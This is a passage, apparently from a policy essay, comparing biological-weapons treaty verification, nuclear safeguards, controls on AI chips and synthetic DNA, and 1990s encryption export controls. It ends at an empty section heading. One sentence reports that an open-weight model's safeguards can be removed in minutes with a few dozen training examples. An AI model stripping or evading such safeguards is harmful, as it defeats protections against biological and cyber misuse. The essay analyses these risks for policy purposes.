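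Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a Soviet biological weapons programme far larger than Western intelligence agencies had supposed. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them, but they saw enough to conclude that the programme was offensive. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and ordered it to stop. Foreign inspectors never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories, so doubts remain about whether the order was fully carried out.

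The treaty's own procedures could not expose the Soviet programme, so the evidence came from an accident and a defector. The 1991 visits suggest that skilled inspectors can recognise a weapons programme, although these inspectors already knew from Pasechnik what to look for.

The treaty also failed to reassure the Soviets. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had ended its biological weapons program, but the treaty provided no way to prove it.

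### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light, many governments wanted to add inspections to the treaty. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to on-site visits. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but some combinations could help. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some production plants. A new organisation would have sent small teams on routine visits, and members could have asked it to investigate a suspicious site.

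On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol and said that no amount of redrafting would make it acceptable. Its first objection was that inspectors would miss violations. A weapons programme can fit into a small building, use the same equipment as a vaccine plant and remove the evidence before inspectors arrive, so a clean inspection report might help a violator avoid suspicion.

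Supporters replied that inspections could deter cheating without catching every case. A state would have to keep a false declaration consistent with its records, its purchases and what its staff told inspectors, year after year. Supporters could point to Iraq, where UN inspectors found that the country had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and that it could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents for weapons. But those inspectors had sweeping powers because Iraq had lost the Gulf War, and the protocol would have given its teams much weaker ones.

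The second American objection was that visits would expose secrets. Drug companies feared losing production methods and valuable strains of microbes. The government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed classified biodefence projects that the United States had left out of its yearly reports to other members. One involved a test model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials said the work was defensive and legal, but other governments might well have asked to examine it more closely.

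Supporters answered that the draft let hosts restrict what visitors saw, as the chemical treaty does. But the more a host can hide, the less inspectors can learn. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts both American objections for a technology in the dead zone, that inspectors would see too little and that they would see too much, even though the two seem contradictory. The protocol would probably have been poor at finding a hidden programme but of some use in making one riskier. Whether that benefit justified the exposure depended largely on how much a state had to hide, and the United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and a large biodefence programme.

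Verification has become more technically feasible since 2001. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, points to open-source information and microbial forensics, the study of a germ's traces to work out where it came from. Both offer more now than they did then. He adds that a gap remains between what is technically possible and what member states will accept.

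### What stands in for verification

Since 1987 members have exchanged yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on high-security laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) counts 60 states that filed every year from 2020 and another 76 that filed at least once. As of mid-2025, 35 had never filed. The paper attributes missing reports mainly to a shortage of staff and money, more than to political resistance, so a missing report is weak evidence that a state has something to hide.

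Filing a report is weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union filed reports from 1987, when its secret biological weapons programme was near its peak. Many reports are also closed to the public. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published by Georgetown Security Studies Review, cites a 2025 count in which 74 of 113 reports were restricted.

The treaty leaves each state to police its own citizens, and some were slow to pass laws for this. The United States, one of the treaty's depositaries, did not pass a law specifically against private biological weapons until 1990. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 made such laws compulsory for all countries, including those that had not joined the treaty. It requires states to stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the related materials and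 exports.

Resolution 1540 is legally binding, but the UN Security Council checks compliance mainly by reading what governments submit. According to Smith and colleagues, 185 of the 193 UN members have submitted the required first report, 124 have since added information, and only 38 have submitted a plan to implement the resolution.

Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate the alleged use of a biological weapon. The General Assembly gave the Secretary-General this role in 1987, and the United Nations keeps a list of experts and laboratories to call on. Investigators have used the procedure for alleged chemical attacks, most notably in Syria in 2013, but never for a biological one. The procedure does not cover secret development or stockpiling, and investigators need a country's permission to enter.

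### Four more years of talks

In 2022 the treaty's members agreed to discuss verification again and set up a working group to develop ways of strengthening the treaty. The group's mandate, quoted in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), includes "possible legally-binding measures". The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result.

Delegates to the BWC Working Group had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text of their final report by the end of August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. The remaining disputes are among the oldest. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters want to keep the final say. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections, and in August the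 United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

On verification, the draft report would only create another group to discuss it, even if members adopt the whole text. Under a compromise proposed in August and recorded in a United Nations transcript, the group would consider prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The report would also set up one body to review new science and another to organise cooperation, which would at least give the treaty more of an institution.

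The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree that week so that a conference in 2027 could adopt the report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement.

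### Could AI do the verifying?

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after 24 years of American resistance. Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

The proposal had little follow-up. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the United States gave the working group no paper on it and instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. There, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. Near the end, he called for new thinking on verification but did not connect it to AI.

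An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary trial in which software would compare states' reports with public information such as scientific papers, budgets and purchases. If a busy laboratory suddenly stopped publishing, for example, an analyst could look into it and a government could ask about it. The method would work best on open countries, so they might face more questions than secretive ones.

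Biopreparat's weapons work would have been hard for such a system to detect, because its institutes did enough real civilian work to explain much of what outsiders could read about them. A false alarm could also do damage. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with missiles, partly because a soil sample seemed to link it to nerve agents, but never produced convincing proof. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) reasonably concludes that AI can help analysts but cannot replace human judgement about who is complying.

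### What an unverified ban is worth

Some argue that a ban nobody can verify is worse than none, because honest states disarm and become less vigilant while dishonest ones continue their programmes. The Soviet programme, which continued after the ban, supports this view. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes, and the treaty has no procedure that could settle the matter.

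The Soviet case shows that a state can cheat on a huge scale for years, but not that the treaty left other states worse off. The United States had decided to give up its own biological weapons before the negotiations finished, so it did not disarm because of the treaty. Western governments underestimated the Soviet programme, but the belief that such weapons were of little use probably contributed to that mistake as much as any trust in the treaty did.

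The opposing view is that the treaty has made biological weapons illegitimate at very low cost. CBW Events points out that these weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared fifty years ago, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The treaty's role is hard to prove, because the difficulty of making the weapons and their poor military value would have discouraged states even without it.

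Better evidence for the treaty comes from what happened after Pasechnik defected and revealed the violation, which the treaty had not detected. Because the Soviet Union had signed, Britain and the United States could demand that it end the programme, and Yeltsin could cite a legal obligation when he ordered it shut down. Without the treaty, the programme would have been as lawful as the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and the two governments would have had no legal grounds for their demand.

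An unverified ban is therefore most useful when states lose little by obeying it even if others cheat. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because it had nuclear weapons and did not want biological ones. Giving up nuclear weapons without verification would have been reckless.

### A pledge about AI

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that countries begin with limited deals on AI, such as a promise not to use it for biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He also asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about AI were no reason to constrain it with new global governance (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

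Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses such an agreement as unrealistic. Lewis argues that the great powers would first need to share a fear of the danger, as they did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss it seriously. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention counts against the first point, since the powers agreed to it mainly because they thought they were giving up little. It also suggests that any agreement they reached would not include inspectors.

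How much an unverified pledge would be worth depends on what it covers.

| Pledge | Cost of keeping it if others cheat | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Not to use AI to make biological weapons | Low for most states, since the weapons are already illegal | A defector, an accident or an attack |
| Not to publish the weights of models that give serious help with such weapons | Moderate, since a developer may lose users to less careful rivals | Anyone can download the model and test it |
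| Not to build AI above a certain level of ability | High, since a state could fall behind its rivals | Intelligence about data centres, or a leak |

The first pledge is close to the 1972 treaty, and the favourable view of unverified bans applies well to it. It would add little to what states have already promised, because making a biological weapon is illegal whatever tools they use. It would be valuable if it added new duties, such as requiring every state to make it a crime to adapt a model for making biological weapons. Resolution 1540 is a precedent for such a requirement, though its follow-up has been patchy.

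The third pledge would be dangerous without verification. Governments expect AI to bring large military and economic advantages, so each would have a strong reason to cheat and would suspect the others of cheating. The reasoning that made inspections seem unnecessary in 1972 does not apply to AI.

For open-weight models, compliance with the second pledge is easier to check than compliance with the biological treaty was. Anyone can test a published model, including for abilities that fine-tuning brings out, whereas nobody could examine a Soviet laboratory without Soviet permission. Testing after publication comes too late to recall the copies, but it could still show that a developer had broken the pledge and give governments grounds to demand changes before its next release.

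None of these pledges would reveal what private users do with the copies they already have. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet about 15 years passed before a senior insider reached the West. When a few people fine-tune a model at home, there are far fewer potential witnesses, and a mistake releases nothing into the air. They are more likely to attract attention when they try to buy biological materials.

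## Controlling the material when the knowledge is public

Someone who learns from public sources how to make a weapon still has to get the material. Nuclear policy has concentrated on that step since soon after the Second World War. In March 1946, five consultants to the US State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a way to control the material in what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The United States then had the world's only atomic bombs, and many Americans hoped to preserve that monopoly by guarding the secret of how to make them.

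Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, did not expect secrecy to work. Competent scientists everywhere already knew the basic physics, and the industry needed to build a bomb was much like the one every country wanted anyway. The officials who reviewed the plan estimated that explaining it to other governments might cut the time a capable country needed to build a bomb from five years to four.

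The consultants also rejected a simple ban enforced by inspectors. Making fuel for power stations involved mostly the same steps as making it for bombs, so inspectors would have to watch everything. One type of enrichment plant alone would need about 300 inspectors, and good scientists would not want such dreary work.

Uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* noted that control would be far harder if clay or iron could do the same. In a passage reproduced by Atomic Archive, it therefore proposed an international authority that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. If a country then opened its own mine, that alone would be a warning, and nobody would have to prove what the mine was for.

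The United States took a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Uranium ore also turned out to be much more common than experts had thought. But a weapon needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants. Later controls concentrated on these materials and the plants that make them.

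### Two tests of secrecy

The American government ran the Nth Country Experiment to test how much protection secrecy gave. In spring 1964 Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb that would give a small country real influence over its neighbours. Neither had worked on weapons. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left.

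They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), they could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, in case a facial expression gave something away. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a finished design. A weapons designer later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima.

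The experiment is good evidence that secrecy could not keep the design from a capable team. It is weaker evidence that anyone could do it, because the three participants ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and never had to make anything. A cost estimate attached to their report put the plants for producing plutonium at $60 million, plus about $10 million a year and several hundred staff. Plutonium was the main expense of the hypothetical programme.

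A 1979 court case showed how hard it is to suppress an account once its sources are public. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said everything in it came from unclassified sources. The government replied that public facts could become dangerous when someone selected and combined them, an argument people now make about AI models.

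In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the judge stopped publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb also takes a large, sophisticated industry, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He also weighed the risk of wrongly restricting the press against the risk of nuclear war, and reasoned that only the first mistake could be corrected later by a court.

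The ban lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne, a government laboratory, wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the idea. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the idea in another letter, which a newspaper also printed. The government gave up, and the article appeared that November, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts.

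Five countries had hydrogen bombs at the time of the case. Since then only India and North Korea have claimed to test one, and both had already been producing fissile material for years. Publishing the article seems to have mattered much less than the judge feared, although nobody can rule out that it saved some programme a little time.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept its safeguards on all their nuclear material. The safeguards are based on a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming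 everything else was ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound, 1–3 months in used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

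Safeguards then work roughly as follows:

1. The state declares its nuclear plants and materials and gives the IAEA details of each plant's design.
2. The operator divides the plant into areas and measures all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one.
3. At intervals the operator measures what is there and compares it with the books.
4. The state reports the figures. Inspectors take their own measurements and samples, and check the seals and cameras that they have left in place.
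5. The IAEA decides whether it can account for the material. If it cannot, and the state does not explain why, the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

The comparison in step 3 is a mass balance, like the one that inspectors make at chemical plants:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should have 420 kg left. If staff find only 417 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. That is unremarkable if the measurements have a standard error of 2 kg, but alarming if the error is 0.5 kg.

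The method is weakest at very large plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel. A 1% error on that amount is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors at such plants also rely on cameras and seals and stay on site constantly.

Conversion times help determine how often inspectors visit. Inspectors traditionally aimed to check separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, used fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year.

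A bomb can be made with less material than the IAEA's "significant quantity". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg. The IAEA's threshold reflects its budget as well as physics, because adopting the lower number would require it to inspect about twice as often, which it cannot afford.

Export controls cover the equipment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. Seven supplier countries began meeting the next year, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group they formed now has 48 members. Members agree to sell nuclear items to states without nuclear weapons only if those states accept full IAEA safeguards. After Iraq used ordinary industrial imports in a secret weapons programme, the group added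 a list of dual-use goods in 1992, including certain pumps, valves and lasers.

*The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) also describes the group's weaknesses. Its rules are voluntary, nobody checks how members apply them, and members have argued over exceptions that Russia and China claimed for sales to India and Pakistan. Members also share less information as relations between them worsen. But the burden on trade looks small. Export controls of all kinds cover about 2% of the European Union's exports, and governments refuse 0.04%.

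### Why fissile material suits control

Four properties of fissile material make the system possible. It is scarce, because almost none occurs naturally in a form that a bomb can use. It is costly to make, as the Livermore estimate suggests. It is detectable, because it gives off radiation and the plants that produce it leave traces that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Most importantly, it is necessary, because no bomb design can do without it. Nuclear technology is also a niche industry, so monitoring it disrupts little else.

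In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine. Controls on material explain only part of the difference, because many countries that could have built a bomb relied on an ally's weapons or decided they did not want one.

### Where the controls failed

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, left a Dutch engineering firm with designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and a list of companies that made the parts. He found a way around export lists, which at the time mostly named complete machines and major components. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Khan's suppliers traded steel parts, magnets and electrical gear separately, and the buyers assembled them later.

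A. Q. Khan bought centrifuge parts for Pakistan before selling parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 American and Italian officials took five containers of centrifuge parts off a ship bound for Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) reports that the network had agreed to supply a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts.

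Much of Libya's equipment never left its packing crates, partly because the country lacked people who could use it. The unopened crates cast doubt on a suggestion made in 2007 by Mark Fitzpatrick, an expert on the network, that Libya could have had a bomb by then. Iran and North Korea, which had more engineers, developed what they bought and went on buying parts for themselves. A study of this trade, cited in a review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concluded that export controls alone are unlikely to stop it where buyers are determined.

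A centrifuge enrichment plant is also easier to hide than a reactor, because it can be small and uses relatively little power. Iran secretly built two such plants, which became public in 2002 and 2009. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them. In November 2026 Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* reported that inspectors had never seen another plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the year before. The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

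The IAEA also cannot say where Iran's most sensitive uranium is. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) puts the last estimate at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. Enriched to 60%, that stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Through safeguards, the IAEA knew fairly precisely how much there was until its inspectors lost access, but safeguards have provided no information about what has happened to it since.

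North Korea was a different kind of failure, because detection worked. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactor but collapsed after the Americans accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments knew what was happening but found no response they were willing to use that would stop it.

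### The argument for controlling a physical input to AI

Many people would like to repeat the nuclear approach with AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can recall or suppress a model's weights after publication.
2. The weights do nothing by themselves. Any harmful use also needs a physical input.
3. That input is scarce, hard to make and hard to replace with something else.
4. Authorities can see who gets the input, or how people use it, without disrupting too much legitimate activity.
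5. So governments can limit the harm by controlling the input, even though the weights are public.

The first two premises are sound. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) agree that an AI model, like a bomb, depends on finite physical inputs. Whether the third and fourth premises hold depends on the input and the kind of harm. The two main candidates for control are the chips that run the model and, for biological weapons, the synthetic DNA an attacker might have to order.

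### What it takes to run a leading open model

The three trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 1.5 terabytes when stored at four bits each, a common form of compression. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the whole model.

A user who accepts slow output does not need AI chips. Models of this type use only a fraction of their weights for each token (a fragment of a word). An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2, used 32 billion of its trillion weights. At the same ratio, Kimi K3.1 Pro would use about 96 billion, and an ordinary server with two terabytes of memory could probably run it at a few words a second.

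The best public figures for thousands of agents come from DeepSeek's description of its own service in early 2025. Over one day, the service used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, and generated 168 billion tokens. Each request received about 21 tokens a second, so the service was handling roughly 93,000 requests at once, or 51 per chip. DeepSeek's model used 37 billion weights for each token. A model that used 96 billion would need about 2.6 times as much computing, so each chip could handle about 20 requests at once.

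DeepSeek also reported that the final training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips. Multiplying by 2.6 again gives about 7.2 million chip-hours, if the amount of training text stays the same. The table uses DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 an hour for an H800.

| Task | Hardware | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| One user, slowly | One ordinary server with two terabytes of memory | Tens of thousands of dollars to buy |
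| One user, quickly | One server with eight recent AI chips | About half a million dollars to buy, or tens of dollars an hour to rent |
| 5,000 agents working at once | About 250 H800 chips | $12,000 a day |
| Training a similar model | About 5,000 H800 chips for two months | $14 million, without staff, experiments or failed runs |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because agents that read long documents need more computing and newer chips each do more work. But the differences between the rows are much larger. Training takes an installation that is hard to hide, whereas 5,000 agents need about as many chips as a university might own. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that several American universities have announced research clusters of 100 to 300 advanced chips, and reasonably concludes that such clusters are not necessarily a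 security concern.

### Can governments control the chips?

At the manufacturing stage, chips look like a good chokepoint, meaning a scarce input that governments can watch or withhold. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. No country could copy that industry as quickly as Pakistan copied a centrifuge. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since loosened some of the limits.

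The restrictions have not stopped Chinese companies from training the leading open-weight models. Smugglers supplied some chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American prosecution of a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Chinese companies might have gone further without the restrictions, but nobody knows how much further.

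The case for controlling chips is much weaker when the aim is to control who runs a model that is already public. Millions of capable chips are already in use. Each one works for years and can be reused, so the same chip can serve a hospital and a hacker on the same day. People also have thousands of innocent reasons to own a server with eight AI chips, and few to own a kilogram of highly enriched uranium.

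Costs also fall quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $12,000 a day now would cost about $900 a day in a year and about $70 in two. Gomes cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by only around 30% a year, so most of the saving must come from better software and from smaller models that match older, larger ones. Unlike plutonium, which has never become cheaper in this way, an ability that a limit on chips keeps out of reach this year may not stay out of reach for long.

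For cyberattacks, computing is the only physical input. An attacker needs no rare material, and can rent chips under a false name or break into someone else's machines. Removing a model's safeguards takes even less computing. According to Gomes, the AI Security Institute found that someone could remove them in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

One argument from supporters of chip-level monitoring is that a single slow agent is much less dangerous than thousands working together, which need a cluster that somebody owns or rents out. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global register of advanced chips, identity checks on buyers, and hardware that stops working beyond a set amount of computing unless its owner has a licence. They mainly want to be able to pause the training of dangerous models. They accept that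 better software will erode any fixed threshold, and suggest that regulators revise it regularly.

Gomes proposes requiring chips to prove what they are running before they can work at full capacity. People could still download open-weight models, which many poorer countries rely on because they cannot train their own, but large-scale misuse would be harder to hide. Gomes also argues that simply restricting access would push users towards unsupervised services.

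Supporters can also point out that chips sold before a new rule would soon provide only a small share of the world's computing, because data centres replace their hardware every few years and the total stock is growing fast. This answers the point about existing chips well for training, which needs thousands of chips together, but it does not help much against someone who needs only eight.

The technology is also not ready. Existing chips lack ways for outsiders to verify their location or switch them off remotely, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025, but a smuggler would not install it. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring could expose trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever controls it. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any action against a chip's owner.

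Chip controls are most useful before a model exists, when they can help governments find out who is training it. They would not stop a careful person with one server from running a finished model, and more people will be able to afford that server.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Making a biological weapon takes more than computing, so governments can also look for an attacker at a later step, when they try to acquire the material. Some dangerous viruses no longer circulate in nature, so someone who wanted one might have to build it from synthetic DNA. Most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

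The rules are surprisingly weak. At the start of 2026, no general law in the United States, Britain or the European Union required every seller to screen, though many large companies did so by choice. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that policy, and the deadline passed without a new version. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a wider biotechnology law, which the European Parliament and national governments would have to approve. American senators introduced a bill with a similar aim in early 2026.

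Voluntary screening leaves gaps. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers issued updates that caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Some laboratories own machines that make short pieces of DNA, so they can avoid the companies.

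Plutonium is also easier to track than DNA because it does not multiply, so the IAEA can count kilograms and look for missing ones. A tiny sample of a microbe can grow into a large stock, so a biological "significant quantity" would mean very little, and screening has to stop the first delivery. Screening also does nothing about germs that people can collect from nature or toxins they can extract from plants.

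Even so, synthetic DNA fits the argument better than chips do. It is close to necessary for making some of the worst viruses, a limited number of companies sell it, and each order comes with a name, an address and a sequence that software can check in seconds. Screening would burden honest customers little, since most orders match nothing dangerous. A screening law would work whichever AI model had helped plan the order, and a government could pass one without AI developers' cooperation. But other countries would need to pass one too, because a buyer refused by one company can try a seller abroad, as Iraq did with chemicals in the 1980s.

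## How export controls on cryptography collapsed

Encryption software needs no scarce material, runs on an ordinary computer, and can be copied for almost nothing. The United States nevertheless spent much of the 1990s trying to slow the spread of strong encryption by requiring a licence to export it. By 2000 it had largely given up, and people often cite the episode as proof that governments cannot control software, including AI models.

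### Why the length of a key matters

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each a one or a zero. If the method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys one at a time. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took eight days to break a message protected by a 40-bit key, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long the same machine would have needed to try every key.

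| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 13 trillion trillion years |

The 56-bit key belonged to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for about $250,000 that broke a DES message in under three days. A computer a trillion times faster than the student's would still need more than 900 times the age of the universe to break a 128-bit key.

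### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Codebreaking helped the Allies win the Second World War. Until the 1970s, most American expertise in cryptography was at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The government put encryption on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, because foreigners who encrypted their messages well would be much harder to spy on. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home.

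According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had ordered, officials wanted export controls to delay the spread of strong encryption, which they did not expect to hold back forever. They also wanted to learn about commercial products and influence them, since companies had to show products to the government before exporting them. From 1992 companies could readily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. The council found no technical reason for that key length and guessed that it was a political compromise.

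### From a published idea to the rule of 2000

In 1976, Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key in secret. In a public-key system, each person has a pair of keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it, so strangers can communicate safely over an open network. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, recounts how the NSA scrambled for authority over this kind of research. By the 1980s, however, academics were holding annual conferences on it.

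Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free public-key program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. He had hurried to finish it because a Senate bill, with wording by Joe Biden, said the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages. Zimmermann said he shared the program only with Americans, but it soon reached the internet and spread around the world. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

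Meanwhile, programmers had found a gap in the rules, which restricted the export of code on disk but not on paper. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book that anyone could legally post abroad, and volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version. When another programmer, Phil Karn, asked to export a well-known cryptography textbook and a diskette of the code printed in it, the State Department allowed the book but refused the diskette.

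The Clinton administration tried a compromise in 1993. Its Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but federal agencies would keep a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators who had a court order. Almost nobody outside the government liked this arrangement, called key escrow. In 1996 officials proposed that private companies hold the keys instead. They also offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later ones.

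On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more lenient list of dual-use goods. The White House (1996) cited the widespread use of encryption to protect privacy and the value of the market to the American economy. Much of the old strictness remained. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the Justice Department gained a vote on encryption exports, and that officials could still refuse a licence even when the same product was on sale abroad.

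By then, two academics had challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put his on a website. Both argued that source code is speech and that requiring a licence is censorship in advance, which the First Amendment nearly always forbids. A federal appeals court agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one in May 1999, but withdrew its opinion that September so that more judges could rehear the case. Junger lost in 1998 but won on appeal in April 2000, when another court held that the First Amendment protects source code but left open whether national security might justify the controls.

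The government was already relaxing its controls. In 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products to most countries without promising key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that it would allow exports of products with keys of any length, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could sell strong encryption to private customers almost anywhere after a technical review. Programmers could post most public source code online if they told the government where it was. A month later the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could publish his program.

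### Which cause was decisive

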